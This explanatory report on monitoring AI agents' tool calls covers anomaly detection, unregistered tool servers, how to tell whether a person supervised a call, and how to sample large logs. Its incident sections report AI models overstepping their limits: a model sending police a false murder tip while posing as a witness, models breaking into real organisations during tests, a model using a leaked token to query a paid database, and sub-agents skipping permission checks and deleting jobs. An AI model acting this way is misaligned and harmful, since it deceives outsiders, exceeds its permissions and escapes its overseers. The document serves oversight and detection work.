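A log holds more than counts, so someone could also search it for tools whose sessions all started from a former employee's account, or for tools that run on a timer. Both searches are worth doing, and the first would probably have found the sync in March. The first works by checking the log against the staff list, so it would still miss a tool whose owner is still employed but hasn't thought about it for a year. A timer alone proves little, since many well-managed jobs run on one.

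### What change detection does catch

Change detection is still useful because some common faults change the number of calls. An agent may get stuck in a loop or repeatedly retry a failing service. An intruder may start using a tool that previously had few or no calls. A fall to zero can mean that the tool or its logging has broken.

A simple method uses the median, which is the middle value when the past counts are in order. The spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the middle value of the distances from the median. If *x* is today's count and *m* is the median of the past counts, the score is:

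score = (*x* − *m*) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the spread comparable with a standard deviation when the counts follow a bell curve. A common rule raises an alarm when the score is above 3 or below −3.

Suppose that on nine ordinary days the broker's email tool made 48, 52, 50, 55, 47, 51, 53, 49 and 54 calls. The median is 51. The distances from 51, sorted, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 2. The alarm goes off at 60 calls or more, because 51 + 3 × 1.4826 × 2 is about 59.9. If the agent gets into a loop and makes 400 calls, the score is over 100.

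One extreme day can distort the more familiar mean and standard deviation. If an earlier loop had made 400 calls on the day that had 55, the mean would rise to 89 and the standard deviation to 110. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean would then trigger only at about 419 calls, so it would miss a second loop of 400. The median and the MAD would stay at 51 and 2.

The calendar sync makes exactly 144 calls every day, so its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. A single retry would then count as an infinitely large change. Setting a minimum spread, such as five calls, avoids this.

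A new tool has no past counts to compare with, so reporting the first call to it and the first time each agent uses it is enough for the first few weeks. These reports should alert somebody between reviews to any tool that is missing from the register.

The method misses slow growth. If a tool's calls increase by 1% a day, today's count is only about 17% above the median of the last 30 days, and the score stays near 1.5. After 330 days, the tool is called about 27 times as often as at the start, and the alarm has never gone off. A monitor can catch this growth by also comparing today's count with the count on the day the owner last confirmed the tool.

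Daily totals can also hide a loop inside one session. Forty repeated searches are barely noticeable in a day with 230 searches, but they are obvious in a session that normally has three. So it helps to count calls per session too, although research suggests that counting alone gives many false alarms.

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025), George, Ray and colleagues, also at IBM Research, looked for loops in which a stock-market assistant repeated work without getting anywhere. They labelled 57 of 1,575 runs as having such loops. Their simplest method counted how often one step led to another within a run and flagged the run if any count was well above the run's average.

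| Method | Bad loops found, of 57 | Share of flagged runs that were bad loops |
|---|---|---|
| Counting pairs of steps | 25 | 5% |
| Counting repeated sequences of steps | 50 | 30% |
| Comparing the text of results | 52 | 16% |
| Repeated sequences, then similar text | 49 | 62% |

Counting pairs of steps flagged 525 healthy runs. Changing the threshold reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. At the loosest setting, the method missed one bad loop but flagged 1,179 healthy runs. At the strictest, it missed 49 bad loops and still flagged 240 healthy runs. The researchers explain that healthy agents also repeat steps often. For example, an assistant comparing ten companies has to look up ten share prices.

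Comparing the text of the results mistook useful lookups for repetition, because tables of daily share prices look much alike even when they belong to different companies. Combining two methods worked best, with about 30 false alarms. These results use the best settings for the same 1,575 runs, so they would probably be worse for a different application.

Elastic gives an example of a baseline that uses the location of file reads as well as their number, which makes the rule much more specific. Its coding agents constantly read `.env` files for connection settings, including passwords, so an alarm on each read would be useless. But if a machine normally has about four of these reads a day, twenty in an hour, in folders outside the current project, are worth a look.

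Some harmful calls don't change the call counts. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much a detector can learn without reading the contents of calls. The main test data had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's input, output, or both. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

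The detector scored 0.64 when it had only the tool names, the lengths of the results and a number derived from the arguments. The same type of detector scored 0.917 when it had the text of the arguments and results, catching 77% of the attacks and flagging 11% of the harmless sessions. A simpler model scored 0.975 on the same text. But in one test where the attacker had changed only the arguments, such as a file path, a detector with access to the text caught only 37% of the sessions. These attacks come from a benchmark and most were made in the same way, so the rates may not apply to an office.

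Zavrak also found that testing such detectors on tasks from their training data can inflate their scores. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the score without contents rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The detector had learned which tools belonged to which task, which didn't help it with new tasks. Anyone buying a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks it hadn't seen.

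When an agent skips a necessary step, the problem is even harder to notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because the remaining steps look like ordinary tool use. If the broker's agent stops checking a customer's identity before it sends a policy, the email count doesn't change.

### Tool servers that are on nobody's list

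The group "called but absent from the register" contains tools that got in without an installation review. The security organisation OWASP includes them in its *MCP Top 10*, a beta list of the main risks of MCP systems, under the name "shadow MCP servers". These servers run without the approval or supervision of the organisation using them. Developers and researchers often set them up for experiments, with default passwords and loose permissions.

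A scenario in Microsoft's *MCP09*, a guide to this risk for customers of its Azure cloud, shows how such a server gets forgotten. A data science team puts a server on the public internet for a conference demonstration, with the admin password `conference123`. The demonstration goes well, and the team forgets about the server. Three months later, an outside researcher finds it, along with the passwords it holds for internal databases. Microsoft labels this a real-world scenario but names no company, so it is best read as an illustration.

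The guide recommends refusing to start any server in the cloud account unless it is labelled with its approval, owner and security review date. The office should also search regularly for servers without these labels. This is a good way to fill in the register, because people have to name an owner while they still remember why they want the server. The rule doesn't cover servers on laptops, and a label still satisfies it after the named owner has left.

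The most quoted figure on how common unknown agents are comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of organisations had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT hadn't known about. The press release says that 82% "have unknown AI agents" in their systems, but the survey question covered agents that had already been discovered, and a single forgotten script was enough to count. In the same survey, 68% said that they had good visibility of their agents.

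Token Security, which sells software for discovering AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The result is believable, since an organisation had to find only one unknown agent in a year to be counted, but it doesn't measure how many unknown agents a typical organisation has or how much they do.

Elastic's count is better evidence in that it comes from a log rather than people's impressions, but it covers only one software company, and Elastic also has a product to sell. Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' environments, which found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Both figures cover people who write software or work with those who do, so an insurance broker should expect lower numbers.

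An unregistered server appears in a log only if something records its calls. To find the others, the office has to search the machines. The program by Canale and Soulis does this every hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. It can find a server's settings even when nothing is running. Home-made agents without settings are harder to find because the program can detect them only while they are running. About one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. If the scans were independent, five would find such an agent 87% of the time, but a scan that always runs on the hour could miss a job that always runs at ten past. The program also missed agents that ran very briefly and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

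Canale and Soulis argue that these searches will become more important, because agents make new tools and some of those tools make more. They express this as a formula for *X*, the number of unapproved scripts, servers and other tools in an organisation:

*X* next month = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X* now + *ρA*

*δ* is the share of tools that the organisation removes each month. A share *φ* of the tools can act as agents themselves, and each of those creates *σ* new tools a month. The last term is the number of tools that people create with their agents, where *A* is the number of people and *ρ* is the rate per person.

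If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the total grows exponentially. In the paper's example, existing tools add 10% to the total each month. If an organisation removes 5% a month, the total keeps growing, but if it removes 15%, the total levels off at ten tools per employee, which is still ten times the level without agents.

The numbers are made up to show the pattern, and the authors know of no measurement of how often such tools create others. The formula also has no upper limit, although employees' attention and budgets would set one. The formula's practical point is modest and probably correct. An office can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found, so building the register once is not enough.

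### Seasonal jobs, shared credentials and renamed tools

Even a good alarm produces many false alarms if it runs often enough. Checking 14 tools every day means 420 checks a month, and if 1% of them raise an alarm for a harmless reason, that is about four false alarms. Checking Elastic's 300 servers daily would produce 90 a month. Three causes of false alarms come up repeatedly, and the register can help with each.

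Monitoring can wrongly flag a seasonal tool both when it is idle and when it is busy. Suppose the broker has a tool that prepares tax statements. It receives no calls from February to December, so the monthly match lists it as idle. In January it receives 900 calls in a week, and the change detector raises an alarm. A short note in the register's field for expected use, such as "every January, about 900 calls", can prevent both mistakes. Keeping daily counts for at least 13 months also helps, because someone can then compare this January with the last. Counts by tool contain little personal data, so they are easier to keep than the arguments of the calls.

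A detector that analyzes the sequence of steps can also misclassify routine jobs as attacks. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on about 81,000 examples, roughly 90% of which concerned attacks, and then tested it on 30 recorded workflows. It correctly flagged 9 of the 15 malicious workflows, but it also labeled 10 of the 15 harmless ones malicious and the other five suspicious. One harmless workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report was labeled data theft. The test was very small, and Del Rosario blames the lack of harmless examples in training. Any detector that wasn't trained on an office's month-end reports could make the same mistake.

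Shared credentials make it hard to tell who uses a tool. If five well-known tools all run on Tom's old access token, a search for accounts of people who have left will wrongly list all five as abandoned. It is worse when a forgotten tool appears to have an owner. If the calendar sync runs on the office manager's token, a report sorted by token will list it under a current employee, even though the office manager may never have heard of it.

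Logging the credential and whoever started the session in separate fields helps, but many organisations may be unable to fill them in. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of surveyed organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Giving each tool its own token solves most of the problem and also shows which tools would stop if somebody cancelled a token.

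A renamed tool shows up as two findings. If an update changes `sync_calendar` to `calendar_sync`, the old tool becomes idle and an unknown one starts receiving 144 calls a day. The timing usually reveals the rename, because one stops when the other starts and the total stays the same. A separate fingerprint of only the schema will confirm the match if the inputs haven't changed, whereas a fingerprint of the whole definition changes with the name.

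Before joining the two rows, someone should check that the server's address is the same, because a malicious server can copy another tool's inputs as easily as its name. They should also reread the description, since the update that changed the name may have changed other things. The register can then keep the old name as an alias. The date of the last confirmation should stay the same, because changing it would restart the count of 47,520 calls from zero without anyone confirming that they need the tool.

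## Detecting calls made with no person watching

Finding calls made with no person watching requires the log, because a call record can contain evidence of whether a person approved the call or could have seen it. A tool register doesn't show this, even if it names an owner for every tool. The calendar tool in Priya's office has an owner who uses it every day, and it still moved eleven meetings at two in the morning.

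### Four levels of supervision

A log can sort calls into four levels.

| Level | What happened | Fields that identify it | Why the inference may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually approved | A person allowed this one call | Approval type, approver and time | The person may have clicked without reading |
| Person active | A standing approval let the call through while a person was using the session | Approval type, time of the person's last input | The person may have been looking at something else |
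| Nobody active | A standing approval let the call through after the person had stopped using the session | Approval type, time of the person's last input | The person may have been watching without typing |
| Automatic start | A schedule, an event such as an incoming email, or another agent started the run | What started the session, parent call | Somebody may have been watching anyway |

Most of these fields are already in the record of Sam's invitation. The exception is the time of the person's last input, which the agent client has to add. A short piece of SQL can then assign the level:

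```sql
CASE
  WHEN approval_how = 'individual'   THEN 'individually approved'
  WHEN started_by_type <> 'person'
    OR parent_call IS NOT NULL       THEN 'automatic start'
  WHEN time_sent - last_input
       <= INTERVAL '5 minutes'       THEN 'person active'
  ELSE 'nobody active'
END
```

The check for individual approval comes before the check for a parent call. The record of Sam's invitation has a parent call because a sub-agent sent it, but it belongs with the individually approved calls because Priya clicked to allow it. Without that click, it would count as an automatic start even with Priya at her desk, because many people see only a sub-agent's final answer. Calls marked "nobody active" or "automatic start" are the ones to treat as unsupervised.

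The five-minute limit is a judgement call. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so someone who types a request and waits will usually still count as active when the agent finishes. But in early January about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and a person who watched all of it without touching the keyboard would count as absent for most of that time. A longer limit would count more calls as supervised after the person has left. The short limit is probably better, because checking a few supervised calls by mistake does less harm than missing an unsupervised one.

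A job set up under the office manager's name can look like a session the office manager started. The SQL would then mislabel its calls as "nobody active" instead of "automatic start", but would still count them as unsupervised.

An approval click is the best evidence of supervision in the log, but it proves only that somebody clicked. The client can also record when the dialog appeared, which shows how long each approval took. If Priya allows a 400-word email to a supplier 0.8 seconds after the dialog opens, she hasn't read it. A longer gap doesn't prove that she has, because she could have spent forty seconds reading carefully or talking on the phone. These times are most useful in aggregate. When nearly every approval in the office takes less than a second, the dialog has stopped working as a check, and the office can see this from totals without timing individual employees.

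### What phone apps did while nobody was looking

Smartphones had a similar problem a decade earlier. Android users approved an app's permissions once, at installation, and the app could then use them at any hour. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, modified Android to write a log entry whenever an app requested a protected resource, such as the phone's location. Each entry recorded whether the app was visible and whether the screen was on. Thirty-six people used the modified phones as their main phones for a week.

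The apps made 27 million requests. About 12% came from an app the person was using, and 13% from a background app that gave some sign of running, such as playing music. Another 15% came from apps that gave no sign of running while the screen was on, and 60% came while the screen was off. So 75% of the requests were invisible to the phone's owner.

Roughly two-thirds of the requests that apps made while invisible were mundane, either checking for a network connection or keeping the phone awake. Location requests mattered more. On an average day, apps obtained each person's location 3,881 times while invisible and 758 times while visible.

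At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request, and asked them to pick the request from five options. Participants chose correctly 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it was in the background, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People often couldn't tell what data a visible app was taking, so "person active" may not mean that the person knew what a call was doing. Participants wanted to block 43% of the background requests and 29% of the visible ones.

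Asking people every time would not have worked. The 12 permissions that Wijesekera and colleagues considered sensitive came up 213 times an hour per person, and anyone answering that many dialogs would soon allow everything. The researchers also argue against asking only the first time, because a person may say yes while using the app and not expect it to use the same permission later with the screen off. Standing approvals for agents have the same weakness, since a user may click "don't ask again" while rearranging Thursday's schedule with the assistant, without meaning to authorise changes at two in the morning.

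One remedy is to ask for permission again when circumstances change. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a model that learns when to do this on a phone. The most useful of the features collected were which app was in the foreground and whether the requesting app was visible. An agent client could use a much simpler rule and apply a standing approval only while a person is active in the session.

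The phone study was small, and its percentages don't apply to agents. Even on phones, only about 44% of the checks on the 12 sensitive permissions gave an app any sensitive data.

### Why an 18% share needs a breakdown

Suppose the assistant in Priya's office made 1,000 calls in September that changed something. People approved 120 of them individually. Another 700 ran under a standing approval with a person active, and 180 ran with nobody active, including scheduled calls. The unsupervised share of these calls was 18%.

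Nobody can tell from that number whether the office has a problem. A breakdown by consequence and reversibility is more informative:

| What the 180 calls did | Calls | Harm if the call was wrong | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed and labelled documents | 110 | Small | Yes, at any time |
| Moved internal meetings | 45 | Small | Yes, until people act on the notice |
| Changed customers' records | 16 | Possibly large | Yes, if the old value survives |
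| Sent emails or forms to outsiders | 9 | Possibly large | No |

The nine messages to outsiders make up 0.9% of the 1,000 calls, and a person could read them all in a few minutes. The 110 filings hardly need review.

If a manager looks only at the 18% and demands a lower figure, the easiest way to comply is to have staff approve 80 of the filings by hand. That lowers the share to 10% but gives staff 80 more dialogs to click through, and the nine messages still go out with nobody watching. Another office with the same 18% share could be in far more danger if all 180 of its unsupervised calls were payments.

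Whether a call can be reversed depends on how soon someone tries and whether a record of the old value exists. Someone can move a rescheduled meeting back the same morning, but not after a colleague has bought a train ticket for the new date. They can restore a customer's old address only if the log or the customer database kept it, which is worth checking before marking such calls as reversible.

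The 18% is also uncertain. If the person had walked away during a tenth of the 700 "person active" calls, 250 calls, or 25%, would have been unsupervised. This uncertainty matters little for filing documents, and the office can avoid it for emails and payments by requiring approval for each one.

### Automatic approval and human involvement in real use

Anthropic made similar measurements of real agents in its autonomy study, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it could count those in which the user had turned on full automatic approval. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. These calls cover many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could only analyse each one separately. It had Claude judge from the context whether a person was involved and whether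 the action could be undone.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that someone was paying attention during that turn. Users may have watched some of the other 91% of turns carefully and been away for others. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

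In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where the number of steps makes approving each one less practical.

The 73% estimate for calls with a person involved is probably too high. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude's judgements that nobody was involved were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes wrongly judged that somebody was, for example when the agent was only analysing a message a user had written. However, Anthropic couldn't see what customers' software did afterwards, so some calls that looked unsupervised may have waited for a person's review.

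The sample has other limits. It covers only Anthropic's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. An agent that makes a thousand small edits counts a thousand times. Some of the calls were tests or simulations, which Claude couldn't reliably distinguish from real work. The remaining 27% includes calls that only read data, so it isn't comparable with the 18% in Priya's office.

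Anthropic concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits when people interrupt them less, but the phone study supports its conclusion, since people who face constant dialogs stop reading them. Anthropic prefers that people be able to monitor the agent and step in. That can't protect anyone during a nightly job unless the software alerts somebody, which requires a rule for which calls should trigger an alert.

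### The false homicide tip

Such a rule has to catch incidents like one at Anthropic. At 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which carries ABC News's account, gives the time and text of the tip.

In an automated internal test, the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police information about killings. The model filled in the site's form as if it were a witness. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", named a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

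Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model also left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have replied. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change this view.

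The test's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for the banned actions would probably not have flagged the tip, which contained no real person's details and involved none of the other banned actions.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that police said they found no unauthorised access to their systems. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the call, and told the police on 7 October. The company ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

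Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip and the other cases in the report as having "minimal real-world impact". The police objected to the delay and stressed how serious it is for an AI system to pose as somebody with knowledge of a homicide. Both descriptions can be true, since the impact was small partly because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control caught the message. Officials have not explained why it did. Police also say that a person reviews every tip before it goes further, so the filter was not the only safeguard.

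An extra instruction might not have prevented the tip. In a different evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal.

### A rule that would have flagged the tip

A rule against false tips to the police, written after the event, would not catch other kinds of incident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, which such a rule would miss. Monitoring software also had no practical way to determine on 18 July that the tip was false.

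A log could have recorded two simpler facts: an automated process had started the session without anyone approving the submission, and the submission sent text to an organisation outside Anthropic. A rule based on both facts would flag any unsupervised call that sends data to an outside party.

The supervision levels cover the first half of the rule. The second half is easy to check for an email tool, because the recipients' addresses are in the arguments. It is harder for a browser tool, whose call may only be a click on a button, so the log also needs to include the web request that the click caused. A POST request usually sends data and a GET request usually fetches a page, though a GET request can also send data out in its URL.

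In Priya's office, the rule would flag the nine messages to outsiders in September. It would also flag calls missing from the table of changes, because a call can send data out without changing anything. If the nightly budget job looks up exchange rates once per run, it would send figures to the currency service 30 times that month, bringing the total to 39 flagged calls. If six of the nine messages were meeting reminders to regular suppliers, two were replies to strangers, and one was a web form, most of the 39 calls would be routine.

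The autonomy study allows a rough estimate, for agents in general, of how many calls are both irreversible and unsupervised. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were as likely as any others to have no person involved (about 27%), roughly two calls in 1,000 would be both. For the insurance broker's 12,000 calls a month, that is about 26. The true figure could be from zero to eight in 1,000, because people may watch irreversible actions more or less closely than others. The rule would also flag many calls that this estimate leaves out, such as web searches, if the office counts a search query as data. Anthropic found that agents that automatically send meeting reminders were highly autonomous but scored only 1.7 out of 10 for risk. The rule would flag every such reminder that goes to an outside guest.

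An office can cut the number of flagged calls by exempting routine transfers it has already approved. If Priya's office exempts the supplier reminders and the currency lookups, only three flagged calls remain in September, each with an unfamiliar recipient or an unusual form. Each exemption should name both the recipient and the kind of data. If it names only the currency service, nobody will get an alert if the assistant starts sending full invoices instead of round totals.

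Exemptions would not have helped in Anthropic's test, where the agent kept visiting sites it had never used before. If such a test covers 10,000 pages and the agent submits something on one in twenty, the rule produces 500 alerts, and a reviewer could easily miss a false tip among them. Blocking is better in that setting because the test doesn't need strangers to receive its forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

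The rule does not cover calls made while a person is active. In another of the reported cases, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. The model used a token to query a database that normally costs money. If the researcher was at the keyboard, the rule would not have flagged the query. The rule also misses harm that stays inside the organisation, such as a nightly job that deletes the only copy of a file. The office therefore needs a second rule for unsupervised calls that nobody can undo.

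If an alert had gone out on the Saturday night and somebody had read it at nine on Monday morning, the Philadelphia tip would have been detected in about 34 hours instead of 72 days. Nobody would have had to find it in old transcripts, of which Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million for an earlier investigation. But the police would still have received the tip. To prevent that, the client or gateway has to hold the call until a person approves it, so a nightly job's message waits until morning. Most offices can accept that delay for a web form sent to a stranger, but an automatic reminder about an eight o'clock meeting would arrive too late to be useful.

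## Reviewing logs that are too large to read

In Priya's office, the rule for unsupervised calls that send data outside flagged 39 calls in a month, few enough for one person to read. A company whose agents make millions of calls would get too many flags to read, and nobody can write a rule for a problem they haven't thought of. It can also read a random sample of the log or have a language model read the records.

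| Method | Finds | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, read by a person | Common problems, including ones nobody expected | Nearly all rare problems | A person's time for each record |
| Fixed rule | Every record that fits its description | Anything its author didn't foresee | Writing the rule and clearing its false alarms |
| Language model | Problems that depend on wording or context | An uncertain share of every kind of problem | Computing for each record, and clearing false alarms |

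Suppose 600 of the insurance broker's 12,000 calls in September, or 5%, put the policy number in the wrong field. Someone who reads 100 random calls has a 99% chance of seeing the fault, even if nobody suspected it. But if a single call sent one customer's file to another customer, the same sample has less than a 1% chance of including that call.

A rule that compares each recipient with the customer's address on file would find that call and could check all 12,000 in seconds. The rule would miss an email sent to the right address with the wrong customer's details in it. A language model might detect the mismatch, but it might also miss it or give a different answer the next day.

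Reviewers don't need a model to extract facts that a log already records in a field. *Transect* (2026) describes a program for studying records of agents' work, which has two kinds of scanner. The "structural" scanners copy out recorded facts, such as who approved a call, without using a model. The "judged" scanners use a model to classify what the agent did, and the paper warns that these labels can be wrong.

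*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests giving the model a broad request first, such as "identify any errors", and then narrowing it. It also suggests offering an "other" category with room for an explanation. Without that category, a model is likely to put unfamiliar problems under familiar labels, and the reviewer loses its main advantage over a rule, which is that it can flag problems nobody anticipated.

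### Anthropic's search for break-ins

In the first half of 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to attack an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, which built the tests, knew this until July.

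Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The evidence had been in the transcripts (the full records of each run) for about three months, and it took two days to find once somebody searched for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that, until then, evaluations had generally received only an automated review of a sample of transcripts after the fact.

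The July search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic says it used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had left out. These contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of a third party's machine. It happened in January, three months before the earliest break-in Anthropic had announced.

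The first failure was not knowing which logs existed. Nobody had given the reviewer the transcripts that contained the January incident, so a better reviewer would not have helped. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Both questions are worth asking about any log search, because the number of records searched does not show what the search covered or whether it missed anything.

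Before anyone starts searching the logs, an office can list every system that produces call records, with the dates and number of records for each. It can then compare the list with what the search covered. Sequence numbers and bills help to check the list itself.

Some activity isn't in any log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody was logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

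After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. They came from its security researchers' work, many other evaluations, training environments and sub-agents, so they are records of evaluation and training and reveal little about agents in ordinary offices. The search had two stages:

1. A cheap scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
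2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

This search found the four known incidents again and no other case as severe. Finding them again is a useful check, because missing them would have shown that the search was broken, but it is a fairly easy one, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. The result covers only harm that leaves an internet address in the transcript. If an agent had deleted the only copy of a local file, the transcript might never have reached Claude. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases, on the scale of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

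### What a random sample would have found

The four incidents comprised seven runs, because in one of them four separate runs attacked the same company. If someone had read 10,000 random transcripts instead, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been about

7 × 10,000 / 481,000,000 = 0.015%

or one in 6,900. To have a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 35% of the transcripts, which is 167 million.

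The chance of finding one of the seven depends heavily on which runs are sampled. The July search covered 141,006 runs, including six of the seven, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would have had a 36% chance of containing at least one. Narrowing the log to the right tests made reading 10,000 runs more than 2,000 times as likely to turn one up, but it also excluded the seventh run, from January.

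Whether a monitor samples whole runs or single calls affects its chance of seeing an attack. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 2,070 actions, and roughly 150 of them, near the end, were part of its attack on the real company. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic monitored some internal traffic at a rate of 25% and some at 0.2% or less. A monitor that samples 0.2% of runs has a 0.2% chance of picking that run, while one that samples 0.2% of all actions has a 26% chance of picking at least one step of the attack.

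A single call can be hard to judge without its context, so a good compromise is to pick calls at random and read the session around each one. This picks long sessions more often than short ones, so anyone estimating the share of sessions that went wrong has to correct for that.

### The rule of three

If a reviewer finds no problems in a random sample of *n* records, the true rate of problems in the log could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. People often conclude from such a sample that the whole log is clean, which the sample does not establish.

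The reasoning is short. If a share *p* of all records is bad, the chance that *n* random records are all good is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With any higher rate, a clean sample would be a surprise.

If the office manager at the insurance broker reads 300 of September's 12,000 calls and finds nothing wrong, the rate of bad calls could still be 1%, or 120 calls. If a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's 481 million transcripts had contained no bad ones, the rate could still have been 0.03%, or about 144,000 bad transcripts.

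The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises every problem. The first 300 calls of the month are not a random sample, because they leave out any problem that started on the tenth. If the reader notices only half of the problems, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

For rare problems, sampling is most useful as a check on the other methods. After the rules and the model have flagged calls, a person reads a sample of 300 that neither flagged. If two of these are real problems, the methods probably missed about 80 in the whole month, though an estimate based on two cases is rough. Reading the flagged calls can't show how many problems were missed.

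### Why a good reviewer still raises mostly false alarms

Nearly all of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed must have been harmless. If a reviewer wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, it would raise about 9,200 false alarms. Even if it also flagged all seven real runs, only about one flag in 1,300 would be genuine. A person who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks, to check them all.

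A vendor could truthfully call this reviewer 99.9% accurate on harmless records. It would raise about 12 false alarms a month on the broker's 12,000 calls, but it would have raised 481,000 on Anthropic's transcripts without the scan for internet addresses.

Many false alarms have the same cause. If 4,000 flags all point to one harmless test server, a reviewer can read a few, confirm what the server is, and clear the rest together. It also helps to sort the remaining flags by how much harm each call could have done, most harmful first, because the reviewer is most alert at the start.

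People who have cleared hundreds of false alarms tend to expect the next one to be false too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An office can similarly ask for a one-sentence reason each time someone clears a flag on a call that sent, paid or deleted something.

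### Measured error rates

The best published error rates for ordinary agent work come from auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a model, instead of the user, decides whether a risky call may run. Auto mode reviews calls before they run rather than in a stored log, but the task is much the same.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real calls from the company's own staff. A quick yes-or-no check flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls. The model then looked longer at the flagged calls, which reduced the false alarms to 0.4%. However, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the two checks together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone.

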